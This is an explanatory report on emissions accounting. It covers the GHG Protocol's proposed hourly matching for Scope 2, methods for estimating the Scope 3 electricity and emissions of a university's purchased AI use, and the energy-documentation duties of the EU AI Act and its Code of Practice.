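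A simulation by EPP, an advocacy group that wants companies to buy clean power in poorly electrified places, produced a very different result. Its teams avoided the fewest emissions in the round with hourly accounting, largely because the exercise gave them fewer purchases that would count and made them spend part of their budget on hourly modelling. The result follows from how expensive the designers assumed the accounting would be, so it is weak evidence about the power system. The assumption is fair to raise, though, because a company with a fixed sustainability budget has to pay for the accounting out of it.

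The proposal also does not require the clean power to be new, as critics on both sides have noticed. A technology company could sign a contract with a forty-year-old nuclear plant in the same region, match its data centre's use in almost every hour, and report almost no emissions. The deal would add no clean generation, and the plant's previous customers would get more of their electricity from gas. The cap on standard supply would block the deal if the plant were publicly owned or if a regulated monopoly charged all its customers for it, but not if the plant sold into an open market, as many American nuclear plants do. Several respondents to the consultation therefore asked for a rule that only newer projects count. The lack of such a rule seems the most important omission if the aim is to lower emissions and not just to describe purchases accurately. Ireland goes further by requiring data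 centres to match most of their demand with additional renewable supply.

Google is the best-known corporate supporter of hourly matching. In 2020 it set a goal of running on carbon-free energy in every hour, on every grid where it operates, by 2030. It now tracks its clean energy with granular certificates, which show the hour of generation, and is expanding their use (Stauffer, *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy*, 2026). Because it built this tracking years earlier, it would also have an advantage over its competitors under an hourly rule. Support extends beyond the technology industry. In June the Climate Group, a non-profit, started a business coalition for round-the-clock clean power (BusinessGreen, *Climate Group launches 24/7 Carbon Free Coalition*, 2026), and 13 investors with more than $1.2 trillion in assets called for the Scope 2 guidance to be updated (Stone, *'No longer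 fit for purpose'*).

### Counting avoided emissions instead

Apple, Amazon and Schneider Electric have warned the Protocol that tougher rules will slow companies' purchases of clean energy. Some opponents want to keep annual matching and make hourly matching optional. Others, including Amazon and Meta, which helped found the Emissions First Partnership, want credit for the emissions a purchase avoids, wherever the clean power plant is.

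Their case rests on the fact that a tonne of CO2 does the same damage wherever it is emitted, but a solar farm avoids more CO2 in some places than in others. Suppose the operator in the example can pay for a new 100 GWh solar farm in either of two places. On its own grid, which already has a lot of midday solar, the farm displaces fossil generation only part of the time and avoids 20,000 tonnes a year. On a distant grid that burns coal all day, it displaces coal at 900 grams per kWh and avoids 90,000 tonnes a year. Hourly matching on the local grid rewards the operator for choosing the local farm, even though it avoids less CO2. Gavin McCormick, who runs WattTime, a non-profit that calculates the emissions such choices avoid, told Trellis that this approach is a third option, cheaper and with more impact than either side's.

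RECS, an association for the certificate market, makes a related criticism in its response to the consultation. Two companies could both report matching 50% of their use by the hour, even if one did so when clean power was scarce and the other when it was abundant. Their costs and their effects on emissions would differ greatly. The objection is sound, but it applies more strongly to annual matching, where both companies could report 100%.

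Nobody can observe avoided emissions, so the 90,000 tonnes depends on judgements about which plants would have run without the solar farm and whether a developer would have built the farm without this buyer. If the developer would have built it anyway, the true figure is zero. The company making the claim has an interest in both judgements. If it could subtract 90,000 tonnes from a 40,000-tonne total, it would report negative emissions while its data centre still drew power from gas plants in the evening.

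GHG Protocol explained before the consultation that avoided emissions belong beside the Scope 2 total, not within it. In July 2025 the board declined to send a proposed avoided-emissions metric to consultation as part of Scope 2, according to GHG Protocol's *Summary of ISB Meeting* (2026). It passed the work to a separate project on actions and market instruments, which covers the effects of companies' actions outside their own inventories. A separate consultation on methods for estimating avoided emissions ran alongside the Scope 2 consultation.

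### The consultation and its aftermath

The consultation ran from 20 October 2025 to 31 January 2026 and drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries. Companies, industry groups and consultants sent 62% of them, and non-profits and academics sent 13%. Of the 909 respondents who rated hourly matching, 70% gave it little or no support, according to One Stop ESG's *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Revision* (2026). Only 22% were strongly in favour, and among businesses only 12% were, according to Trellis' *What’s next for the GHG Protocol’s Scope 2 overhaul*. Non-profits and academics were evenly split.

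The most common objections were that the rule would discourage companies from buying clean energy, that the data and auditing would be a burden, and that hourly matching should be optional. The figures mainly measure opinion among those who would have to comply, and the Protocol told respondents beforehand that the consultation was not a vote. Its chief executive, Tim Mohin, told Trellis that a plurality of respondents want a more rigorous standard, which can be true even if most dislike this version. Respondents broadly supported the exemptions and the legacy clause.

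The proposal would also make the location-based method more precise by requiring companies to use the most precise emission factors that are free and public, matched to the detail of their own data. For a site with hourly meters on a grid with hourly factors, that means 8,760 readings a year instead of 12. This is a real burden for companies with many sites. Of 458 respondents who rated the cost and effort of this part, 86% put it at 4 or 5 out of 5, according to GHG Protocol (2026). Almost half of those who gave a date said they would not be ready until after the 2030 reporting year. Tenants often have no access to their landlord's meters, and many grids publish no hourly factors. Operators of large data centres face far fewer of these problems because they have good meters, a handful of very big sites and staff who already manage power minute by minute. If the rule were phased in by size,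 as some respondents suggested, large data centres would have to comply first.

In July 2026 the board looked for a way to satisfy both camps. GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026) describes their rival theories. Under one, clean-electricity purchases cut emissions only if the supply is new and matches the buyer's consumption in time and place. Under the other, a large, cheap market with few restrictions brings in more money for renewables. In an informal poll, a supermajority of members supported developing two market-based figures, each with its own requirements and permitted claims. The members did not decide whether companies would have to report both, could choose, or would have to report one of them.

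Under this plan, the operator in the example might publish a strict figure of 24,000 tonnes or more and a loose figure of zero, alongside its location-based figure of 40,000 tonnes and perhaps an estimate of the emissions it has avoided. Anyone who read all the figures would learn more than they do from today's reports, but few customers will read them all, and a company that can choose which figure to feature will lead with zero. The three-year argument over hourly matching would then shift to which figure counts towards targets and legal duties. The Protocol leaves that decision to regulators and target-setting bodies.

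The revision has also been delayed. The consultation document gave late 2027 as the expected date for the final standard. The Protocol has since agreed to merge its corporate standards with those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and GHG Protocol (2026) now plans a joint consultation in the second quarter of 2027 and publication in the last quarter of 2028. Its consultation page still gave the 2027 date in November 2026. Companies would have a transition period after publication, so most of the growth in data centres' electricity use that the IEA projects to 2030 will probably be reported under the 2015 rule. Uncertainty over the rules may already be affecting purchases. John Powers, a former Schneider Electric executive, told Trellis that fewer businesses signed contracts for new solar and wind power in 2026. He blamed the wait for clear accounting rules and high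 prices, which demand from data centre companies has pushed up.

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) has moved faster than the Protocol. Its new corporate net-zero standard leaves hourly matching optional for now, according to Trellis, but Wright (2026) reports in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* that major electricity users will have to disclose how closely their use matches renewable generation hour by hour. A data centre operator with a target under the standard could still report zero market-based emissions, but it would have to publish its hourly matching figure as well.

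## How a university counts the emissions of the AI it buys

The emissions from a university's chatbot subscription belong in its Scope 3 emissions, under Category 1, purchased goods and services. The university does not know how much electricity its use caused, and the invoice lists seats, tokens or just a price. A data centre's operator can meter its electricity, so the argument over the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's revision is about which emissions to attach to each kilowatt-hour. The university has to estimate its kilowatt-hours before that choice matters.

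### Why customers count at all

The largest companies in the EU, those with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover, must disclose Scope 3 emissions for every significant category if climate change is material to their business. The European Commission adopted revised reporting standards on 3 July 2026, and they apply to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2027, according to the accountancy firm Grant Thornton. The revised standards call for companies to show purchased cloud computing and data-centre services as a sub-category of Category 1 where applicable. *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories* (Llopis-Garcia, 2026) treats this as the legal basis for reporting purchased AI.

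California's plan to require the same from 2027 is now in doubt. The state's regulator had proposed to start with five of the fifteen Scope 3 categories, including purchased goods and services, according to the law firm White & Case. On 9 November 2026, the day before the first Scope 1 and 2 reports under SB 253 were due, a divided federal appeals court held that the law's Scope 3 duty probably violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Companies, including those that buy AI services, would have to collect data from their suppliers or use industry averages. The court thought neither was accurate enough to justify the duty, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026).

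The court let Scope 1 and 2 reporting go ahead. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the court accepted studies in which mandatory reporting of this kind cut emissions by about 7% to 8%, whereas California had offered no relevant evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions. The ruling is preliminary. A lower court must now decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without the Scope 3 requirement. If not, the Scope 1 and 2 requirements could be struck down too.

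Even without such a law, many universities count their Scope 3 emissions because they have set net-zero targets. For *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026), Garland and Heneghan found usable Scope 3 totals for 21 Australian universities, though these follow no common boundary or method. The researchers then modelled how much the universities' use of AI would add.

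### The energy of one request

Garland and Heneghan had no data from any provider, so they worked out what a provider's servers must do to answer a request. In words, the energy is the server's power multiplied by the time it spends reading and writing tokens, then scaled up for the building and the rest of the fleet:

E = (P ÷ 3,600) × (T_in × t_in + T_out × t_out) × PUE × 1.31

E is the energy in watt-hours and P is the server's power in watts. T_in and T_out are the numbers of tokens the model reads and writes, and t_in and t_out are the seconds of server time per token read and written. Dividing by 3,600 converts watt-seconds to watt-hours. A server answers many requests at once, so the time per token is one request's share of the server's time, which is far shorter than the user's wait.

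The factor of 1.31 comes from Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft. It is the product of 1.08 for demand that rises and falls over the day, 1.10 for the network inside the data centre and 1.10 for spare capacity. The allowances for demand and spare capacity are illustrative, and nobody has measured them at a particular provider.

In this example, a server draws 7,000 watts and, at illustrative speeds, reads 50,000 tokens a second and writes 5,000. A student pastes in 1,000 tokens and gets back 400. Reading takes 0.02 seconds of server time and writing takes 0.08, so the server uses 7,000 × 0.10 ÷ 3,600 = 0.19 Wh. Multiplying by a PUE of 1.2 and the fleet factor gives 0.31 Wh. If the model instead writes 8,000 tokens in response to the same question, including its reasoning, the request uses about 5 Wh, sixteen times as much.

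The speeds are hard to estimate because providers of closed models do not publish their models' size or hardware. Garland and Heneghan took four large open models with published designs, calculated how much arithmetic and memory traffic each token needs, and worked out how fast a common type of Nvidia server could handle it. They tuned one efficiency setting on six published speed benchmarks and tested the method on 13 others, where 12 predictions were within a factor of two. This is a reasonable check on speed for open models, but it does not test energy use or any commercial service.

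The median request in the model uses 0.297 Wh, close to the figures from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which Garland and Heneghan did not use to tune the model. The match with Microsoft's figure is not fully independent, because the fleet factor, the assumed range of PUE and the convention for server power all come from Microsoft's study.

| Task | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| General chat | 0.14 Wh | 0.26 Wh |
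| Long document | 0.17 Wh | 0.32 Wh |
| Code completion | 0.21 Wh | 0.46 Wh |
| Answer based on retrieved documents | 0.46 Wh | 0.86 Wh |
| Reasoning | 0.85 Wh | 1.60 Wh |
| Deep problem solving | 2.42 Wh | 5.46 Wh |
| All tasks together | 0.30 Wh | 0.80 Wh |

### From one request to a campus

Garland and Heneghan estimate the number of messages in a year by multiplying the number of people by the share who use AI in a given week, the messages each active user sends per week and the number of active weeks in the year. For example, if 65% of 23,000 students and staff each sent 30 messages a week for 38 weeks, they would send 17 million messages. The assumed message rates draw on ChatGPT consumer data, which imply about 26 messages a week per active user, and on reports from two American universities, where the figures were 34 and 49.

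The researchers then assigned each message a task type, such as general chat (20% to 40% of messages) or deep problem solving (2% to 10%). Some messages also start an agent, which makes further calls to the model. Because nobody knows the true values, the researchers ran the calculation many times, each time drawing every uncertain input at random from a plausible range. This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, gives a spread of results instead of one number.

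For a university with 20,000 students, the average result is 17.3 MWh a year at the level of use estimated for 2026, and 90% of the model runs fall between 3.1 and 47.1 MWh. If the university bought licences and built AI into its teaching and administration, the average would be 53.9 MWh. A 2030 scenario with heavy use of agents gives 287.4 MWh, with a range from 41.5 to 830.7 MWh. All these figures are modelled, and no university or provider has metered the actual electricity use.

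At the carbon intensity of the Sydney grid, 468 grams per kWh, using 17.3 MWh emits about 8 tonnes of CO2. The same amount of electricity would emit from about 0.4 tonnes on a low-carbon supply to 13 tonnes on an even mix of coal and gas. At the 2026 level of use, emissions are typically around 0.1% of the Scope 3 totals that the 21 universities report. In the 2030 scenario, which assumes a 20% cut in other Scope 3 emissions, the median share is about 1%, and a few universities could approach 5%.

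### Skewed requests and hidden calls

If the university's sustainability office multiplies the energy used by the median request, 0.297 Wh, by the 17.2 million messages that people typed, it gets 5.1 MWh, which is 70% below the modelled total. In the 2030 scenario, the same method gives a figure 93% below the total.

One cause is that requests vary widely in size. The 10% of requests that use the most energy account for 58% of the electricity and raise the mean energy per request to 2.7 times the median.

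The other cause is that agents and tools call the model without anyone typing a message. The model answers 1.13 calls per message in the 2026 scenario and 2.17 in the 2030 scenario. These extra calls also tend to be larger, because an agent feeds retrieved documents and earlier results back into the model. A university can use the paper's figures to correct the mistakes one at a time.

| Calculation | 2026, observed use | 2030, heavy use of agents |
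|---|---|---|
| Typed messages × median | 5.1 MWh | 19.2 MWh |
| Typed messages × mean | 13.7 MWh | 51.5 MWh |
| All calls × mean | 15.4 MWh | 111.7 MWh |
| All calls × their own energy | 17.3 MWh | 287.4 MWh |

The last step also corrects for the campus's mix of tasks differing somewhat from that of the requests used to calculate the mean. In 2026, about 70% of the shortfall comes from using the median, and the rest comes from the hidden calls and their larger size. If providers published a mean instead, a university could use its own message count to get within about 20% of the modelled total. In the 2030 scenario, this method would capture less than a fifth of the total, so the university would also need to know how many calls its agents make and how large they are.

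### The assumptions behind the 2030 figure

The difference between 17 and 287 MWh comes almost entirely from assumptions about behaviour. In the 2030 scenario, the most likely message rate is 80 a week instead of 30, and agents account for 78% of the electricity, up from 8%. Garland and Heneghan considered published research on agents when choosing the number of agent runs and the number of calls per run, but had no university data to fit these numbers to. They drew the amount of extra text that agents feed back into the model from a range of 3,000 to 50,000 tokens per call, and this text accounts for 43% of the 2030 electricity.

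They also assume that chips and models stay as efficient as they are today. A 17-fold improvement would bring the university's 2030 electricity use back to the 2026 figure of 17.3 MWh. Oviedo and colleagues think that gains of 8 to 20 times are possible over a similar period, and the IEA reports that recent gains have been even faster. An eightfold gain would leave about 36 MWh, twice the 2026 figure. The 287 MWh is therefore best read as an estimate of how much more computing a campus might demand, not as a forecast of its electricity use.

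The model may underestimate even today's electricity use because it rejects requests longer than 128,000 tokens. The calls in Zeke Hausfather's coding logs averaged over 200,000 tokens, though most of those were re-read, which takes little energy. He used 170 kWh in eight weeks, or about 1.1 MWh a year at that rate. Sixteen people working that way would use about as much electricity in a year as the model assigns to the whole university in 2026. A sustainability office with limited time would probably learn more from finding people who use AI this heavily than from refining its estimate for everyone else.

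### Counting from the bill

Llopis-Garcia, of SOMA AI in Barcelona, starts with whatever records the customer has. His method sorts each AI service into one of four tiers, so a university might use several tiers at once.

| Tier | Customer's data | Calculation | What the provider has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The provider's own carbon report | Use the figure as reported | Emissions for that customer's use, with their assurance status |
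| 2a | Tokens | Tokens × emissions per token | Token counts for each model, with cached input shown separately |
| 2b | Messages or seats | Convert to tokens, then as in 2a | Message counts and, ideally, the name of the model |
| 1 | Spending | Euros × average emissions per euro | Nothing beyond the invoice |

Tier 3 is empty because no major provider offers independently assured carbon reports for one customer's use of one model. Google Cloud's carbon tool comes closest, since it reports the Gemini API as a separate product. Amazon's tool puts AI services under "Other". Microsoft's dashboard for its office software leaves out the Copilot assistant, according to Garland and Heneghan.

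Tier 1 is easy to use but crude. The usual emission factor is an average for all computer services, including software development and consulting, and dates from before the AI boom. For the same purchase, it gives 1.7 to 12.3 times the emissions of a physical estimate. Switching to a smaller model or a cleaner region changes the Tier 1 estimate only if it changes the price.

Tier 2a works best for customers who pay by the token. Reading a token takes less energy than writing one, so Llopis-Garcia counts a token of fresh input as 0.30 of an output token and a token of cached input as 0.05. He then divides the total by 1.339, because the benchmarks behind his energy figures already include some reading. Suppose a research group's bill shows 10 million output tokens, 20 million fresh input tokens and 100 million cached input tokens. That is (10 + 6 + 5) ÷ 1.339, or about 15.7 million effective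 tokens out of 130 million billed. Counting every billed token as an output token would overstate the computing about eightfold.

The emissions per token come from measurements of open models. Llopis-Garcia adds the energy used by the rest of the server, idle machines and the building, and applies the region's carbon intensity. He then adds emissions from manufacturing the hardware, building the data centre and a share of the model's final training. This wider boundary follows the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, whose Category 1 covers everything upstream of the customer. Garland and Heneghan count only the electricity for running the model. Closed models are assigned to one of three size classes, often based on a name such as "mini" or "ultra". If the product does not identify its model and the vendor documents no default, as with Microsoft's Copilot, the customer has to use the highest class.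 Emissions per token differ twelvefold across the classes, so the choice of class can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation.

Most universities buy seats, which puts them in Tier 2b. If the product reports no message count, the default in that tier is 30 messages a month for each active seat. Garland and Heneghan's most likely value for 2026 is 30 a week. The two groups of users are not quite the same, but two careful methods still differ about fourfold in their estimates of chatbot use, before any calculation of energy. A message count from the provider would settle this with very little effort.

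Llopis-Garcia's two worked examples support looking at heavy users first. AI use at a 200-person firm causes 8.5 kg of CO2 equivalent a year, while fifty developers using coding agents cause 2.1 tonnes with a mid-sized model and 8.3 tonnes with a top model. His factor for mid-sized models is 0.039 kg per million billed tokens on an average grid. He calls this the low end of its range, and a less efficient provider would raise it 2.8 times. Published estimates of the energy per query are also 2.4 to 7.2 times higher than his for models of that size. He says nobody has tested the method against metered energy.

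### A passport for every request

*GreenPassport* (Lu, 2026) counts emissions for each request. It focuses on AI services that cross borders, where a customer in one country sends prompts to a data centre in another. It adds the emissions from sending the data there and back to those from the computing.

In Lu's worked example, computing a 500-token answer to a 10-kilobyte prompt takes an estimated 0.24 Wh. With a PUE of 1.2 and site electricity at 50 grams of CO2 equivalent per kWh, that comes to 0.0144 grams, and network transmission adds 0.0004 grams. Transmission adds very little for short text, but it makes up 66% of the total in Lu's document-heavy workload.

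A "passport" for a request must record the model, the chip, the type of server, the site, the network route, the source of each figure and a comparable local service. The scheme rejects incomplete entries, and a service can earn a "lower-carbon" label only if its worst-case emissions are lower than the local service's best-case emissions. A customer usually knows its own region and the name of the service it calls, but the provider holds nearly all the other information. Even with that information, a campus with 17 million messages a year would need the provider to fill in the passports.

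The strict rule on labels is the most useful part of the proposal, as Lu's own case shows. A buyer in the central United States could apparently cut emissions by 88% by sending requests to a hypothetical site in western China with clean electricity. The saving drops to 35% when the Chinese site is compared with the best American alternative, in Oregon. When Lu varied the uncertain inputs 50,000 times, the Chinese site was clearly cleaner than the local service in only 42.5% of cases. Lu also reports that the system never overstated a label in testing, but the tests checked whether it followed its own rules, so they provide little evidence that the emissions figures are right.

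Lu's energy estimates have a median error of 23% on open models whose energy use has been measured, compared with 53% for EcoLogits, an established estimation tool. *SEALing the Gap* (Pathania, Mehra and colleagues, 2026) reports errors of 5% to 7% for a similar approach at Accenture, as long as the model is no larger than those the estimator was trained on. For larger models, the errors rise to between 25% and 32%. For a closed model, the customer also has to guess the model's size and the chip it runs on. These tools are therefore likely to be less accurate on a commercial chatbot than on open models.

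### A rate for each unit of work

The Software Carbon Intensity specification became an international standard, ISO/IEC 21031, in 2024. Its authors at the Green Software Foundation, which develops standards for measuring software's emissions, have since extended it to AI. The score is

SCI = ((E × I) + M) ÷ R

E is the energy used in kWh, including energy used by hardware that is reserved but idle. I is the carbon intensity of the local grid, M is the share of the hardware's embodied emissions assigned to the job, and R is the number of units of work. The user calculates M by multiplying the hardware's total embodied emissions by the fraction of its lifespan that the job takes up and by the fraction of the machine reserved.

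Say a department rents two of a server's eight chips for 100 hours and uses 200 kWh on a grid that emits 400 grams per kWh. E × I is 80 kg. If making the server emitted 6,000 kg and it will run for five years, or 43,800 hours, M is 6,000 × (100 ÷ 43,800) × (2 ÷ 8) = 3.4 kg. If the two chips process 500 million tokens in those 100 hours, the score is 83.4 kg divided by 500 million, or about 0.17 grams per thousand tokens.

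The unit depends on the kind of AI. Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026) lists these for the organisations that use a system:

| System | Unit of work (R) |
|---|---|
| Language model | Token |
| Image generator | Image |
| Video generator | Second of video |
| Agent | One run of a workflow |
| Document reader | Page |
| Translation | Character |
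| Speech recognition | Second of audio |

Developers of models use other units, such as a training token or a parameter. Buying carbon offsets does not improve the score.

The workflow unit suits agents well because it captures all the hidden calls that a figure per message would miss. The token unit can give a model a better score for padding its answers, even though each answer uses more energy, because the fixed energy of reading the prompt is spread over more tokens. Scores are also rates, so they don't provide the total that a Scope 3 inventory needs.

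### Missing hardware data, average grids and audits

Chip and server makers rarely publish the emissions from making their products, so M is often a guess. The Green Software Foundation cites estimates of embodied emissions that range from around 10% to over 60% of a data centre's lifetime total. Llopis-Garcia attributes 2.8% of the emissions from running a mid-sized model on an average grid to the hardware and 1.3% to the building. These shares grow as the grid gets cleaner. In the department's example above, the hardware's share rises from 4% at 400 grams per kWh to 25% at 50 grams. On Llopis-Garcia's figures, the combined share of hardware and building would rise from 4% to about 30% on a grid with a tenth of the carbon intensity. Missing hardware data therefore matters little when a university's requests run on coal or gas, but it is a serious problem when comparing two sites with clean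 power.

The choice of carbon intensity can change the answer more. The average figure is a grid's emissions divided by its output. The marginal figure is the emissions per kWh of the plant that runs harder when demand rises. On a grid that is mostly hydropower, the average might be 50 grams per kWh while a gas plant at 500 grams meets the extra demand, a tenfold difference for the same request. An annual inventory should use the average, because only averages add up to the grid's actual emissions when every customer reports. For a university deciding whether to move its work to another region, the marginal figure is more relevant because it reflects how emissions would change, though it is harder to establish. Lu's comparison of sites relies on annual averages, so its estimated savings might not materialise if the extra demand brought a coal plant into use.

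Organisations calculate their own Software Carbon Intensity scores, and the Foundation concedes that nobody checks them independently. An auditor could confirm every step of Llopis-Garcia's calculation, from the invoice to the total, without learning whether the provider's servers used that much energy. Only the provider can supply that evidence. Garland and Heneghan suggest that universities, when they buy, ask for the mean energy used by each type of task and the number of model calls behind a typical message. Llopis-Garcia's estimate could be improved with even less. If the provider disclosed the electricity each model uses per million tokens, a customer could use those figures instead of the benchmark ones and apply the carbon intensity of the region where the model runs.

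## The energy clause of the EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act already requires providers to document how much energy their models consume, which is close to what a university's sustainability office needs. But neither the university nor the software firms that build products on the models can see these figures.

The European Parliament's June 2023 position included climate objectives, but negotiators diluted them, particularly on the energy used for inference, according to *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024). They settled on a duty to keep records. Irina Orssich, who heads AI policy at the European Commission, gave a practical reason for this at an event in November 2024, saying that negotiators had discussed AI's energy use but "it was hardly possible to measure it" (Euronews, 2024).

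### What providers must document

Article 53 of the Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. Annex XI lists the contents, which include the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". A provider that does not know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources it used. The duty covers the developers of models such as GPT, Gemini and Llama, but not the businesses or universities that use them. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses "systemic risk", a category that mainly covers models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

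The duty began on 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers tend to replace their models within a year or two, so many of them may be withdrawn before the deadline.

Annex XI does not define how to calculate a model's energy consumption. One provider could count only the chips during the final training run, while another could include the whole building and months of failed experiments. The figure also does not measure emissions, which depend on the grid. But kilowatt-hours are easier than emissions to verify and to compare across countries, as the Green Software Foundation concedes.

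### Who may see the figure

Providers must produce the documentation when the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, asks for it, but they do not have to publish it or file it anywhere. National authorities can obtain it only through the AI Office, and only when they strictly need it for their own supervision, for example to check a high-risk product that one company has built on another's model. Article 78 requires everyone who receives the information to protect trade secrets.

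A provider that breaks the Act's rules on general-purpose models risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater, according to White & Case's *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act*. A company with €10 billion in turnover could owe up to €300 million. The same maximum applies to any breach of these rules, and a missing energy figure on its own would be unlikely to lead to a fine close to it.

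### Provisions that could supply a method

Several provisions of the Act could lead to a common way of measuring energy use, but none has yet produced a binding method.

Article 40 requires the Commission to request technical standards from Europe's standards bodies, including standards for reducing the energy that AI systems use over their lifetime. The Commission sent its request in May 2023, many months before the Act was final, according to SDIA, which works on sustainable digital infrastructure. The standards bodies have not delivered the energy standards, so the detailed requirements for documenting AI's energy use remain undefined, according to *Energy and resource efficiency* by the German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur. The Commission must report on progress by August 2028 and may then propose binding measures.

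The process is also hard to follow from outside. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Article 53(5) offers a quicker route because the Commission would not have to wait for the standards bodies. It lets the Commission adopt a delegated act, a binding measure that fills in the details of a law, to set out how providers must measure and calculate the figures in their documentation. The Commission would still have to choose which parts of the system to count, a choice companies make differently in their published figures.

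Article 95 encourages voluntary codes of conduct on environmental sustainability, with clear objectives and indicators to measure progress. A code could help a company compare its own systems from year to year.

### The form in the Code of Practice

Without an official method, providers rely on the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted with input from industry, civil society and academia. The Code appeared in July 2025, and on 1 August the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged it an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*.

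The energy fields are in Oliver and Bommasani's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, cited here by the names of the chair and vice-chair of the group that wrote it. Signatories must document everything listed in its model documentation form, update the documentation when the model changes, and keep old versions for ten years after the model's release. Four of the items on the form concern energy.

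| Item | What the AI Office can request | What national authorities can request |
|---|---|---|
| Energy used for training | Megawatt-hours to two significant figures, or "N/A" | The same |
| Inference | Number of arithmetic operations in a benchmark task | The same |
| Computation used for training | Number of operations to two significant figures | Order of magnitude only |
| Training time | Calendar days and chip-days | A range, such as one to three months |

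Companies that build products on the model receive none of these figures, although the form gives them other information, such as the size of input the model accepts. Oliver and Bommasani encourage signatories to consider publishing some of the documentation, but providers decide whether to do so.

The provider enters the measured or estimated amount of energy used for training and describes its method in about 100 words. If it cannot make an estimate because a hardware or computing supplier has withheld critical information, it may enter "N/A" but must state what kind of information it lacks.

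This exemption is for companies that rent their computing, because the owner of the hardware receives the electricity bill. But the same form calls for the number of chip-days, which renters generally know because they pay for them. The form's example is 400,000 chip-days on Nvidia's A100 and 200,000 on its H100. At their rated power of 400 and 700 watts, the A100s would use 3,840 MWh and the H100s 3,360 MWh, or 7,200 MWh together. The rest of the servers and the building might add half as much again, bringing the total to about 10,800 MWh. This estimate could easily be off by a third, but it is far more informative than "N/A", and the Act explicitly allows such estimates.

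Some providers would have a better excuse. A company that trains on a cloud firm's in-house chips may not know their power draw, and one that buys training as a finished service may know only the price. The provider could still estimate its energy use from the power draw of a comparable chip and disclose that it did so.

### Inference in operations instead of watt-hours

For inference, the provider instead reports how many floating point operations (the basic multiplications and additions of a neural network) the model performs in a benchmark task. The provider also describes the task, such as generating 100,000 tokens, and the hardware, such as 64 A100 chips. The form gives 5.1 × 10^17 operations as an example answer.

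In a footnote, the drafters accept that the "energy consumption of the model" in Annex XI includes inference as well as training. They say they limited the item to the computation because it depends only on the model, while inference energy also depends on other factors.

The premise is correct. Suppose a chip draws 700 watts and can do 10^15 operations a second. At full speed it would finish 5.1 × 10^17 operations in 510 seconds and use 510 × 700 = 357,000 joules, or about 0.1 kWh. Chips seldom reach full speed when generating text, because they spend much of the time waiting for data from memory. At a fifth of the speed and the same power, the job takes 2,550 seconds and uses about 0.5 kWh. An older chip that draws 400 watts and does 3 × 10^14 operations a second would use about 0.19 kWh even at full speed.

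| Same 5.1 × 10^17 operations | Time | Energy used by the chip |
|---|---|---|
| 700-watt chip at full speed | 510 seconds | 0.10 kWh |
| 700-watt chip at a fifth of full speed | 2,550 seconds | 0.50 kWh |
| Older 400-watt chip at full speed | 1,700 seconds | 0.19 kWh |

If those operations generated 100,000 tokens, a 400-token answer would use 0.4 Wh in the first case and 2 Wh in the second, but the entry on the form would be the same. The calculation also leaves out processors, idle machines and cooling, which together made up more than 40% of Google's measured figure for a Gemini prompt.

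The drafters' conclusion is harder to defend than their premise, because training energy also depends on the chips and the building, yet the form requires it in megawatt-hours. One difference is that a developer usually trains a model once, on machines it knows about, while several companies may then run the finished model on different hardware. This makes reporting difficult for an open model that anyone can download, but much less so for Gemini or ChatGPT, whose providers could report the energy that their own service uses. Google has shown that a provider can measure this. Since the provider already has to describe the hardware behind its benchmark, it could also run the task and record the electricity used, which would give the AI Office a physical measurement and the conditions under which it was made.

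The form also has no field for how many tokens the model processes in a year. Without that number, even a perfect benchmark figure would not show how much electricity the service uses. The form's example of training compute is 2.4 × 10^25 operations, which would take about 12 GWh on the 700-watt chip at two-fifths of full speed. At Google's median figure per prompt, answering a billion prompts a day would use about seven times as much electricity in a year. A much larger training run would use more than those prompts, so the AI Office cannot tell from the form whether a model uses more energy in training or in use.

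### The dispute over "N/A"

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who followed the Act through the legislative process, objected to the exemption within weeks of the Code's release. *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that he argued the exemption violates the Act and asked the Commission to fix it when assessing the Code's adequacy. The Commission approved the Code three days after that article appeared.

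In October 2025 the lawmaker complained to the Ombudswoman, arguing that the exemption contradicts the binding text of the law and makes the transparency duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*).

On the wording alone, he seems to have the better case. The Act provides for a known figure or, failing that, an estimate, but not for a blank. The drafters could reply that nobody can estimate without information, and that the exemption applies only when critical information is missing and the provider identifies it. They could add that the Code cannot change the law. According to the Code's opening pages, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office could in theory pursue a signatory that entered "N/A" without good reason. In practice, a company that had filled in an approved form as instructed would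 have a strong defence.

According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, the Commission told Lagodinsky that its role is to decide whether the Code as a whole is adequate, and that it could not amend individual parts. This is a fair reason for not rewriting a document that others had drafted, and rejecting the entire Code over one line would have been drastic. But the Commission could have approved the Code and published its own reading of when "N/A" is acceptable, or begun work on a delegated act under Article 53(5). The form's instructions on method apply only "in the absence of" such an act.

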